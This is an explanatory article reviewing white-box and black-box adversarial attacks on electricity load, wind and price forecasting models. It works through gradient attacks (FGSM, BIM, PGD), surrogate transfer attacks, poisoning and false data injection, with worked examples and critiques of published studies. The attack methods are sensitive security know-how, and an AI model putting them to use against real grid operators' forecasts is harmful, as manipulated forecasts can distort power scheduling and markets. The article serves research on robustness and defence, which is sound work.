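# White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Energy Forecasting Models

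## What do energy forecasting models predict, and what counts as an attack on them?

Grid operators, utilities and electricity traders use energy forecasting models to predict demand, wind and solar output, and prices. They start power stations, buy reserves and place bids based on these forecasts, so anyone who can manipulate a forecast can influence those decisions. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its input data, small enough to pass for ordinary data and chosen to make the forecast wrong.

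Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and parameters and can compute how much each input value affects the forecast. A black-box attacker cannot see the parameters. They can work out the input changes on a surrogate, a substitute model that resembles the target, and hope the changes also work on the target, or they can query the target and learn from its forecasts. Published results on how much the two kinds of attack differ in effectiveness depend heavily on how each experiment defines the forecast, the permitted change and the attacker's knowledge.

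### A day-ahead forecast as a regression

A forecasting model performs regression, which means it maps input values to numbers on a continuous scale. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, built a typical one for Switzerland, where the national load was between about 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts (MW). Their model's inputs for each hour of the recent past are the load, the forecast temperature in cities such as Zurich, Basel and Lucerne, and indicators for the type of weather, the hour, the weekday and the season. It predicts the load at a later hour, up to a day ahead. An operator can forecast further ahead by feeding earlier predictions back in as if they were readings.

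Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) give the general form of a forecasting model in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. The input x holds the last L observations, called the input window, and the output ŷ = f_θ(x) is a forecast for the next H time steps, called the horizon. Training picks the parameters θ that keep ŷ close to the actual values y across the historical data. As the model runs on hourly data, the window drops its oldest observation and adds a new one each hour, so neighbouring inputs share all but one of their observations.

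Operational forecasts follow the same pattern with more data. NYISO, the New York grid operator, forecasts load in each of its eleven zones from historical load and a vendor's weather data, then adds the zones up to produce hourly values for up to 168 hours. ISO New England bases its day-ahead forecasts on weather forecasts for 23 stations from three private vendors, according to its *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use* (2025). It combines the vendors' forecasts and uses the result to search for similar past days and as input to two AI models.

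Forecasts of wind and solar output rely on wind speed and sunlight instead of temperature. Price models can take these forecasts as inputs. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) predicts all 24 hourly prices of a day on the German market from that day's load, wind and solar forecasts and the previous day's prices. Because most of these inputs come from other models, an attack on a load or wind forecast can change the price forecast without anyone tampering with the price model's own data feed.

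An operator could stop using the weather feed, but this would make its forecasts less accurate. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) removed the weather and calendar inputs from their transformer model in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, and its error rose on all three datasets, which ranged from a German transmission operator's whole area to single customers in Portugal.

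The function f can be one of several types of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron, passes the whole window through layers of simple nonlinear units. A recurrent network, most often a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the window one time step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series to detect local patterns. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to weigh time steps against one another. A pretrained foundation model, such as Chronos-2 or TimesFM, is a large network trained on time series from many fields, and it can forecast a new series without further training.

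No type of model is the most accurate on every dataset. In Hertel and colleagues' benchmark, the best transformer-based model had 6.6 to 10.7% less error than the best model of any other type. Chronos-2 came first on the Portuguese customers, whose earlier data was part of its pretraining, but did badly around holidays on the transmission operator's load. In *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Amey N., 2026), TimesFM had the lowest errors for one university building. PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture* describes a control room with eight load models, many of them neural networks. An attacker who has to guess the type of model could therefore easily guess wrong.

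### How wrong is a forecast?

This example uses invented numbers for two evening hours of the Swiss forecast. The error is the forecast minus the actual load, following the convention in *Error measures*, so the error is positive when the forecast is too high.

| Hour | Actual load | Forecast | Error | Error as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 8,000 MW | 8,200 MW | +200 MW | 2.5% |
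| 18:00 | 9,000 MW | 8,600 MW | −400 MW | 4.4% |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, which gives (200 + 400) / 2 = 300 MW. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, which gives (200² + 400²) / 2 = 100,000 MW². The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, about 316 MW. It exceeds the MAE because squaring gives the larger error more weight. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the last column, about 3.5%.

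MAPE lets a reader compare forecast errors for a country with those for a building, but Hyndman and Koehler (2006) noted in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that forecasting textbooks have long disagreed about it. Because MAPE divides by the actual value, the percentage can be meaningless or enormous for solar output, which is zero every night, and for power prices, which can fall to zero or below. Hertel and colleagues avoid this problem for their Portuguese customers by dividing the MAE by each customer's average load.

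Chen and colleagues' LSTM had a MAPE of 1.51% on clean data. Its MAPE rose to 9.04% when an attacker using a surrogate model shifted the temperature inputs by at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit. Degradation, the percentage increase over the clean error, was thus about 500%.

### The perturbation and its budget

The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to the input, so the model computes f_θ(x + δ) instead of f_θ(x). Without a limit on δ, the attack would be trivial, since anyone who can replace the temperatures with nonsense will get a nonsense forecast. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Su and colleagues note that it most often caps the change to each input value, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, which is a bound on the L∞ norm of δ. In the Swiss case, a budget of 4 degrees means that the attacker can change every temperature, but none by more than 4 degrees.

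Other budgets limit how many values the attacker alters, or the average change. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) caps both the share of time steps that change and the size of each change, with the second cap scaled to the variance of the series. A budget means little without its units, because one experiment measures it in degrees and another in multiples of a variance.

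The budget is also only a rough measure of stealth. Chen and colleagues argue that their altered temperature curves could escape inspection because they look much like the originals. This is plausible, but a test against a working detector would be stronger evidence. Kortmann and Cramer found that a budget alone did not rule out physically impossible changes. Their method could add solar output at night, and they had to remove such changes afterwards, along with negative values for load and wind.

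An attacker's changes must also be consistent over time, a constraint that Su and colleagues think most earlier work ignored. A meter reading from 14:00 appears in several successive inputs as the window slides forward. An attack computed separately for each window may raise that reading in one input and lower it in the next, but an attacker can't do both to a single recorded value. The constraint is probably looser for weather forecasts, because vendors replace them with each new run.

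### Poisoned training data and false grid measurements

Two other kinds of tampering resemble these attacks and are often described in the same terms. One is poisoning, which a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes from evasion. Evasion, which includes the white-box and black-box attacks described above, alters the inputs to a trained model when it is used. Poisoning happens during training and damages the model itself.

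*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates a simple case of poisoning by raising or lowering a random share of historical load readings before fitting a regression to them. Models fitted to inflated readings tend to overestimate load. A subtler form of poisoning is the backdoor in *Mind the Intention* (2026), where the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and the resulting model forecasts normally until the trigger appears in its input.

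In practice, an attack on a forecasting model's inputs can also affect its training data. Hertel and colleagues retrained their models every month for two of their datasets and found that this lowered the error. With monthly retraining, a falsified meter reading that distorts today's forecast will later become part of the training data unless someone corrects it.

False data injection originally referred to attacks on state estimation rather than forecasting. Control centres use many meter readings to estimate the present state of the grid, such as the voltage angles at its nodes. In the simplified linear version, readings z and state s obey z = As + e, where the matrix A encodes the layout of the grid and e is measurement noise. The software raises an alarm if the residual z − Aŝ, the gap between the actual readings and those implied by the estimated state ŝ, is too large. Liu, Ning and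 Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to avoid triggering this alarm. An attacker who adds Ac to the readings, for any chosen vector c, shifts the estimate to ŝ + c. The new residual, (z + Ac) − A(ŝ + c), equals the old one, so the added data does not trigger the alarm.

That attack corrupts the estimate of the grid's current state, and the attacker needs control of the right meters and knowledge of the current grid layout, which normally only control centres have. An attacker can shift tomorrow's load forecast by falsifying a temperature, without knowing the grid's layout. The names don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of attack. Kortmann and Cramer remark that energy researchers often use "adversarial attack" and "false data injection" interchangeably, and Chen and colleagues call their own temperature changes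 "false data injection".

### No label to flip

Most of the theory of adversarial attacks comes from classification, where a model picks one of several categories. An attack on a road-sign classifier succeeds if the model labels a stop sign as a speed limit. A forecast has no category to change, so success is harder to define. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that a large disturbance to a classifier's output may leave the class unchanged, whereas in regression the attacker maximises the disturbance itself. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) observes that regression has no natural margins and no formal definition of an attack.

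One option is to count a change in the output as a successful attack only if it reaches a threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), which studies regression from images, requires the output to move by at least a fixed amount. For a load forecast, the operator's reserve could set this threshold. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated grid spare capacity equal to 3% of forecast demand, which would cover an under-forecast only up to that margin.

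A good forecast has to respond to its inputs. Nguyen and Raff, in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018), point out that defences for classifiers try to keep the output the same when the input changes slightly, which makes no sense for regression. A load model that ignored a heat wave, for example, would be useless. So when an attacker feeds the model a false temperature, part of the shift in the forecast may be the correct response to that temperature, and only the excess is a flaw in the model. The excess looks large in the Swiss experiment, where changing the temperature by at most one degree Fahrenheit moved the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, or at least 5% of national load. That seems too much to be the real effect of one degree.

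The direction of a forecast error matters as well as its size. A load forecast that is 300 MW too high in every hour has the same MAE as one that is 300 MW too low, but the high forecast leads an operator to start surplus generators in the day-ahead schedule (unit commitment), while the low one may leave too few running.

The attacker does not know tomorrow's load any better than the operator does. Kortmann and Cramer, as well as Zhang and colleagues, use the model's own clean forecast in place of the unknown true value and push the attacked forecast away from it. This can make the forecast more accurate, for example when the clean forecast is 400 MW too low and the attack raises it by 400 MW.

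### Goal, capability and knowledge

Security researchers gather these choices into a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can change and knows. An untargeted attack is meant to make the forecast as wrong as possible, while a targeted one is meant to steer it in a chosen direction or towards a chosen shape. In their targeted attack, Kortmann and Cramer try to mirror the forecast price curve around the day's average, so that a factory buys power in the expensive hours. Zhang and colleagues scale the forecast, flip it, add a slow drift or shift a few selected hours.

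An attacker's capability is defined by which inputs they can change and how far the budget lets them change those inputs. Chen and colleagues let the attacker change only the temperature feed, reasoning that it comes from an outside service while the operator guards the model. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) instead assumes the attacker controls some of the smart meters or other data endpoints but has no administrative control of the forecasting system.

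Knowledge is the part that separates white-box from black-box, and it comes in degrees.

| What the attacker has | What it allows | Label under NIST's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | Exact input gradients | White-box, or gray-box if the training data stay hidden |
| The model family | A surrogate of the same type | Gray-box |
| Data similar to the training data | A surrogate fitted to the same patterns | Gray-box |
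| Query access | Estimates drawn from the target's own answers | Black-box |
| Public information only | A surrogate built partly on guesswork | Black-box |

Only attackers in the first row, who hold the model's parameters, can calculate its gradients, and they can do so with or without the training data. Attackers in the other rows have to use a transfer or query attack. Papers label these levels of access differently. The "black-box" attacker of Chen and colleagues knows the model family and, in the surrogate experiment, also has the target's training data, which is much more than the term suggests. *QSTAformer* (2025), on assessing voltage stability, calls an attack that uses feedback from the model's outputs "gray-box", whereas NIST would class plain query access as black-box. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses "black-box" more strictly,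 for an attacker who can query a load forecaster but knows neither its algorithm nor its parameters.

The rows are also not strictly ordered, because public information can provide some of what the higher rows list. The Swiss load data came from a public platform of the European grid operators, so anyone can get "similar training data" for a national load model. Household meter readings and the proprietary weather data that NYISO buys are not publicly available. Operators also publish their forecasts. ISO New England's *Three Day System Demand Forecast* gives hourly values for the current day and the next two, and is updated twice a day. An outsider can compare a surrogate's output with this forecast, but can't choose the inputs as they could if they were able to query the model.

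A model's parameters may be public. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) contrasts commercial forecasters such as TimeGPT, which customers can use only through an API, with open models that a utility downloads and runs on its own machines. If the utility uses an open model unaltered and an attacker learns which one, the attacker can download the same parameters and doesn't need a surrogate model.

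## How does an attacker who has the model use its gradients?

An attacker who has the target model's parameters can reuse the calculation that trained it. During training, software calculates how the loss, a measure of forecast error, changes with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each input value, and adjusts the inputs to increase the loss. The rates of change for the input values make up the input gradient, ∇ₓL. Computing it takes about as much work as a few forecasts, so the attacker can do it as often as they like.

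In the Swiss example, the 18:00 forecast is 8,600 MW and the actual load is 9,000 MW. Assume that a linear model with invented weights produced this forecast. For each extra degree Fahrenheit, the forecast falls by 60 MW in Zurich and 30 MW in Basel, but rises by 20 MW in Lucerne. (Fitted models can have an odd sign like Lucerne's when their inputs nearly always move together.) With squared error as the loss, the gradient for input i is 2(ŷ − y)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight. The gradients are +48,000 for Zurich, +24,000 for Basel and −16,000 for Lucerne, so the error grows if Zurich and Basel get warmer and Lucerne gets colder.

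With a budget of 4 degrees, the attacker can lower the forecast by 4 × (60 + 30 + 20) = 440 MW. If all three cities really were 4 degrees warmer, the forecast would fall by only 280 MW. The other 160 MW comes from a pattern of temperatures that real weather would rarely produce.

Coordinating the changes matters more as the number of inputs grows. In a linear model with n inputs of equal weight w, moving every input by ε in its worst direction shifts the forecast by εnw. Moving each by ε in a random direction typically shifts it by about ε√n·w, because most of the changes cancel. The coordinated shift is therefore larger by a factor of about √n, which is 1.7 for three inputs and 200 for 40,000.

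The size of each gradient value also shows which inputs are worth changing. The attack in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* ranks a load model's inputs by gradient size and alters only the top few. *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for wind power.

### One step, many steps and a random start

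The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), first developed for image classifiers, is the simplest gradient attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each value, and moves each input by the full budget in that direction. An input with a gradient of exactly zero does not change.

One step is enough for a linear model that forecasts a single value, because its weights are the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the inputs move, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it further on. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

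x⁽⁰⁾ = x

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)))

If an input has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip function moves it back to that limit. Kortmann and Cramer use ten steps of about 0.13ε each, so an input that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit by the eighth step.

BIM can still get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though a better perturbation exists elsewhere within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Su and colleagues define it, is BIM with a random start. It starts at x + u, where each value of u is drawn at random between −ε and ε. An attacker can run it several times and keep the result with the highest loss. In some papers, the name PGD is also used for attacks that start from the clean input.

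Extra steps usually make the attack stronger, but by very different amounts. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Based Adversarial Attacks and Multi-Level Denoising Defenses*, attacked an LSTM that forecasts the output of a single wind turbine. FGSM at a strength (ε) of 0.21 produced a MAPE of 38.61%. A 60-step version with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, produced 49.05%. It also changed the wind speeds less on average, by about 21% instead of 27%. The step size may explain part of this smaller change, since 60 steps of ε/60 reach the limit only if they all go in the same direction.

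Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw a smaller gain from iteration in *Fre-CW*, where they tried to pull electricity forecasts towards a chosen curve. The forecasts of PatchTST, a transformer, began at a mean absolute distance of 0.247 from that curve in normalised units. FGSM reduced the distance to 0.187 and PGD to 0.185. An attack that adjusted the perturbation with a standard optimiser, using the full gradient rather than only its signs, reduced it to 0.164, and adding a loss on the series' frequencies reduced it further to 0.154.

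A badly tuned gradient attack can cause less error than one that uses no gradients. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, attacked a 12-hour forecast of one customer's electricity use. They limited the attacker by a detector's alarm threshold instead of a fixed ε. Scaling the whole input window up or down caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a very small step size. On a dataset of US births, PGD raised the mean absolute error only from 379.1 to 379.5, while the scaling attack raised it to 922.4. A weak white-box result may therefore reflect the attack's settings as much as the model's robustness, and it makes black-box attacks look better by comparison.

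### The true value lies in the future

All three formulas contain y, the actual value, which a real attacker doesn't know at the time of the attack. Many experiments ignore this because the researchers use historical data, which includes the actual values. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) lists them among the things a white-box attacker knows. Su and colleagues use the actual values in the attack's loss, as do Anand and Pappas, who also use them in their scaling attack. Feng and colleagues' targeted attack aims for a forecast 10% above the actual values.

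This gives the attacker knowledge of the true load, which a real attacker would not have in advance. Suppose the clean forecast is wrong by 400 MW and the attack can shift it by 300 MW either way. An attacker who knows the true load always pushes the forecast further from it, making the error 700 MW. One who doesn't know it pushes the wrong way about half the time, which reduces the error to 100 MW. The average error is then 400 MW, the same as without an attack. If the attack can shift the forecast by 2,000 MW, the average error is 2,400 MW with knowledge of the true load and 2,000 MW without it. Knowing the true load therefore matters most for attacks whose effect is no larger than the model's ordinary error.

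A real attacker has to put something else in place of y, and researchers have tried three substitutes.

| The attacker pushes the forecast | Objective | Gradient at the clean input |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true future | Maximise (f(x + δ) − y)² | Usually non-zero, but the attacker can't compute it |
| Away from the model's own forecast | Maximise (f(x + δ) − f(x))² | Zero |
| Up or down | Maximise f(x + δ) or −f(x + δ) | Usually non-zero |
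| Towards a chosen curve | Minimise (f(x + δ) − y_target)² | Usually non-zero |

The attacker can compute the model's own forecast f(x) and use it in place of the true value y, since the two are normally close, but the gradient is then zero at the first step. In the linear example, the gradient 2(ŷ − y)wᵢ becomes 2(f(x + δ) − f(x))wᵢ. Before the attacker has changed anything, δ = 0, so the bracket is f(x) − f(x) = 0 and every value of the gradient is zero, whatever the weights. FGSM therefore changes nothing, and BIM stays at the clean input however many steps it takes.

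The same thing happens in a neural network. Near the clean input, a perturbation δ changes the forecast by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J measures how sensitive each forecast hour is to each input. The squared deviation is about ‖Jδ‖², and its gradient, 2JᵀJδ, is zero when δ is zero. The attacker therefore starts at a point where the gradient is zero, even though moving in almost any direction would increase the deviation. For a linear version of their forecaster, Anand and Pappas prove which direction increases it most. If the perturbation has a total length of one, the largest possible deviation equals the largest singular value of the forecaster's matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input.

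Any small displacement is enough to start the attack. PGD's random start makes δ nonzero before the attacker first computes the gradient. Kortmann and Cramer instead add white noise to the model's own forecast and push the attacked forecast away from this noisy reference. When there is only one value to forecast, the random draw determines the direction of the attack. In the linear example, noise of +10 MW makes the reference 8,610 MW, so the attack lowers the forecast, while noise of −10 MW makes the attack raise it.

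Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, also maximise the distance from the model's own forecast, but they use particle swarm optimisation instead of gradients. In this method, a group of candidate inputs moves towards the best ones found so far. It needs only the model's outputs, although the paper presents the attack as white-box.

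An attacker who chooses whether to push the forecast up or down avoids the zero gradient by following the gradient of the forecast itself. Min and colleagues do this in both of their wind power papers. This approach also suits an attacker who wants a particular outcome, such as too little reserve, rather than a larger average error. Su and colleagues describe an earlier method by Jiao and others that trains a classifier to predict which direction would do more damage for each input. This amounts to predicting the sign of the forecast's error.

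An attacker has the most control over the forecast's shape when choosing a target curve. Kortmann and Cramer make theirs by mirroring the day's price forecast and tripling its swings, using no other data. Their untargeted attack moved the forecast two to three times further, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. This is because the untargeted attack shifted all prices together, which hardly changes which hours look cheap.

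### Wind farms and weather maps

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) reports early experiments comparing untargeted and targeted attacks on two quite different models. The first, an LSTM, forecasts a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours from the past twelve hours of output and the wind speed forecast for the site. The researchers trained one for each of ten Australian farms. The second, a CNN, forecasts wind power for all of Germany from weather maps, which are grids of 100 by 85 wind speeds. They trained eight of these on different parts of the data.

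The attacker could change only the wind speeds, each by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues based this limit on the power curve of a common turbine, the Enercon E-115. A real change of that size should never alter output by more than 10% of rated power, so any larger shift in the forecast would be a fault in the model.

Their PGD attack took 100 steps of size ε/50 and started from the clean input, so it is BIM under Su and colleagues' definition. A random start had made no significant difference in preliminary tests. It also wasn't needed to escape a zero gradient, because the untargeted loss used the true future values.

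The study used four kinds of attack. The weakest added random noise, trying 100 draws and keeping the one that did the most damage. Untargeted PGD pushed the forecast as far as possible from the truth. Semi-targeted PGD did the same but added a heavy penalty whenever the forecast left a chosen band, such as 50 to 75% of capacity, so that the result would look plausible. Targeted PGD pulled the forecast towards one of four curves: rising, falling, constant or zigzag. For the last two kinds, the study used a robustness score (TARS) from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust).

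| Attack | LSTM, ordinary training | LSTM, adversarial training | CNN, ordinary training | CNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RMSE, % of capacity) | 12.90 | 13.24 | 5.24 | 6.22 |
| Random noise (RMSE, % of capacity) | 13.01 | 13.29 | 5.22 | 6.21 |
| Untargeted PGD (RMSE, % of capacity) | 15.30 | 14.99 | 46.18 | 7.77 |
| Semi-targeted PGD (score) | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |
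| Targeted PGD (score) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |

The untargeted attack raised the LSTM's error by 19% and the CNN's by 781%. It moved the CNN's forecast by about 40% of capacity, four times as much as the turbine's power curve could explain. Noise of the same size barely affected either model, so the CNN was vulnerable specifically to coordinated changes.

The attacker's knowledge of the future probably accounts for most of the damage to the LSTM. If every error and every shift had the same size, the attack would have shifted the LSTM's forecasts by 2.4 points. An attacker who guessed the direction would then raise its RMSE only to about √(12.90² + 2.40²) = 13.1%. For the CNN, the same rough calculation gives 41%, close to the reported 46%. The targeted attacks support this explanation. They aimed at fixed curves, which required no knowledge of the future, and gave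 almost full control over the CNN's forecasts but not over the LSTM's.

In Heinrich and colleagues' example, the LSTM's forecast did not closely match the target until the budget reached 3.0, which is twenty times the standard budget and equivalent to about 10 metres per second. By then the false wind speeds often had the same shape as the power forecast the attacker wanted, so the model's output was reasonable for the weather data it received.

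Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the difference between the models comes from the number of inputs. The LSTM receives one wind speed for each of the eight hours ahead. The CNN receives about 42,500 wind speeds for each forecast value, from five hours of maps, so tiny changes can add up as they do in the linear example. This is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture, region and training data, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

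They also tested adversarial training, in which the model learns only from inputs that untargeted PGD has just altered, paired with the correct outputs. This cut the CNN's error under attack from 46.18% to 7.77% and also protected it against targeted attacks, although some individual forecasts remained easy to manipulate. However, its error on clean data was 19% higher, which would affect the operator every day, even without an attack. The LSTM improved little because it had little room for improvement.

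Later work casts doubt on whether LSTMs are safe in general. The LSTM that Min and colleagues attacked with momentum also forecast a single site, and its MAPE reached 49.05%. But that attack was much less restrained, since a 21% change in wind speed is about 1.7 metres per second when the wind is at 8 metres per second, and Heinrich and colleagues allowed only 0.5. Min and colleagues' model also used wind direction and temperature as inputs. In their paper on dimensionally constrained attacks, Min and colleagues report that their method causes larger errors than Heinrich and colleagues' PGD while changing the data less. They also found that cleaning the inputs with a separate network before forecasting was a better defence than adversarial training and reduced accuracy on clean data less.

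### Attacking only some of the time

The attacks described so far alter every forecast. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTARG* that an attacker would do better to alter only selected ones. They tested a white-box attack on minute-by-minute electricity data from one household in a public dataset and from 25 houses around Austin, Texas, in the Pecan Street database. The target was a CNN that forecasts the next value from a short window of recent readings.

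For each forecast, their system also computes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a set probability. It compares the interval's width with recent widths and attacks only when it is among the widest, which happens in fewer than 10% of time steps. At those steps, it applies FGSM, BIM or a variant of BIM with momentum.

In the best cases, the selective attack produced 2.42 times the baseline error on the Pecan Street houses and 2.17 times on the single household. The baseline is the error under the non-selective attack from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, not the error on clean data. With BIM at the largest budget on the single household, the selective attack's error was only 1.08 times the baseline.

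Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues compute the selective attack's RMSE only over the steps it altered, so that untouched steps don't dilute the result. But errors across the whole series affect an operator. With BIM at the smallest budget on the Pecan Street data, the selective attack had an RMSE of 0.241 and the non-selective one 0.100. If the selective attack altered 10% of steps and the rest had a clean error of 0.05 (a figure made up for illustration), its RMSE over the whole series would be √(0.1 × 0.241² + 0.9 × 0.05²), or about 0.09. That is slightly lower than the non-selective attack's RMSE, if the non-selective attack alters every step. The paper is unclear about whether it does, describing it as attacking every step but also as having about the same attack rate as the selective one.

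The choice of steps is a more serious problem. The attack selects steps with wide prediction intervals, where the model is unsure of the next value, but the paper calls these steps "high-confidence" and states that larger widths indicate higher confidence. The paper itself explains that the intervals widen in volatile periods and narrow in stable ones. So the attack picks steps where the forecast was likely to be poor anyway, and the evaluation measures the error only at those steps.

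The reported results suggest that this matters a lot. As the FGSM budget on the Pecan Street data tripled from 0.05 to 0.15, the non-selective attack's RMSE rose by 64%, from 0.098 to 0.161, while the selective attack's rose by only 12%, from 0.230 to 0.257. Both sets of results are almost exactly linear, and extrapolating to a budget of zero gives an RMSE of about 0.07 for the non-selective attack and 0.22 for the selective one. The relationship may not be linear at smaller budgets, but on this estimate the selected steps would have had about three times the error of the others without any attack.

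Timing could still matter to a real attacker, since many of the selected steps fell in periods of peak demand, when a wrong forecast can do more harm. Measuring how much error the attack itself adds would require comparing the clean and attacked forecasts at the same selected steps, but the paper's results tables don't include any clean error.

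## Why can an attack computed on one model mislead another?

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's parameters can run FGSM or PGD on a surrogate model and give the altered inputs to the target. This transfer attack works to the extent that the two models respond to the altered inputs in the same way. Models that make similar forecasts on ordinary days can still respond differently to altered inputs.

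### Four steps and what each assumes

The attacker first needs data like the target's training data, so they must know which inputs the target uses and be able to get past records of them. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues doubt that attackers can usually get these records, because operators keep historical data in secure systems and someone tapping a live feed sees only recent data. This objection is stronger for household meter readings than for national load, which European grid operators publish. A partial dataset may be enough. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained surrogates on 5,900 images of handwritten digits that the target models had never seen. Attacks computed on the simpler surrogates worked about as well when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the images.

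Next, the attacker trains the surrogate, assuming that a model with similar forecasts will also have similar input gradients. This assumption can fail even when both models are accurate. Suppose Zurich and Basel always have the same temperature in the historical data. One model lowers its load forecast by 60 MW for each extra degree in Zurich and by 30 MW for each extra degree in Basel. Another lowers it by 100 MW for Zurich and raises it by 10 MW for Basel. Both forecasts fall by 90 MW when both cities warm by a degree, so they match on every historical day. But an attacker who uses one model as a surrogate for the other will change Basel's temperature in the wrong direction. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, recommend reducing such differences by training the surrogate on the target's own training set and, ideally, giving it a similar architecture and settings.

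The attacker then computes the perturbation on the surrogate, assuming that the perturbation exploits something the two models share and not a quirk of the surrogate.

Finally, the attacker feeds the altered inputs to the target, but they may not arrive intact. ISO New England combines weather forecasts from three vendors. If it weighted them equally, a 4-degree change to one vendor's forecast would shift the combined temperature by only 1.3 degrees.

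Chen and colleagues, who call this procedure "learn and attack", say its central assumption is that the surrogate behaves like the target on the altered inputs as well as on the training data. If the two models' forecasts differ by at most η on both the clean and the altered input, the shifts in their forecasts differ by at most 2η. For example, if the attack lowers the surrogate's forecast by 500 MW and the models agree to within 100 MW on both inputs, the target's forecast falls by at least 300 MW. An outsider can use operators' published forecasts to check the agreement on clean inputs, but not on altered ones, which often contain combinations of values that are absent from both models' training data.

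### A linear example

In this invented example, a linear target model forecasts one value from three inputs on a common scale, with weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. The attacker wants to raise the forecast and can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. A white-box attacker raises the first and third inputs and lowers the second, each by the full 0.1. This raises the forecast by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.10.

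A black-box attacker has to use the signs of the surrogate's weights instead.

| Signs of the surrogate's weights | Changes to the inputs | Shift in the target's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| +, −, + (same as the target) | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10 |
| +, −, − | +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.08 |
| −, −, + | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | −0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = −0.02 |

The surrogate in the last row has two of its three signs right, but the attack lowers the forecast because the wrong sign is on the input with the largest absolute weight in the target model. In general, the attack shifts the target's forecast by ε(A − D), where A is the sum of the target's absolute weights on the inputs where the two models' signs agree, and D is the sum on the inputs where they disagree. The forecast moves in the intended direction whenever A is larger than D. The size of the surrogate's weights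 does not matter, because the attack uses only their signs.

### The sign of the forecast error

An attacker who maximises the squared error also needs the surrogate to be right about whether the forecast is too high or too low. The sign of each gradient value depends on this as well as on the weight, and in a transfer attack both come from the surrogate.

Suppose the target's forecast is 0.05 too high, while the surrogate's forecast for the same hour is too low. The attack lowers the forecast because that would increase the surrogate's error. If the surrogate's weights have the signs (+, −, −), the target's forecast shifts by −0.08 and its error changes from +0.05 to −0.03, so the attack makes the target's forecast more accurate.

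| Signs of the surrogate's weights | Target's error if the surrogate's forecast is also too high | Target's error if the surrogate's forecast is too low |
|---|---|---|
| +, −, + | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| +, −, − | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| −, −, + | +0.03 | +0.07 |

In the bottom right cell, the surrogate is wrong about both the direction of the error and the most important weight. The two mistakes cancel, and the target's error grows slightly.

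As in a white-box attack, the direction of the shift matters less when the shift is large. Even a shift in the wrong direction increases the size of the error once the shift is more than twice the clean error. For example, if the budget doubles to 0.2, the shift of −0.08 becomes −0.16 and the target's error becomes −0.11.

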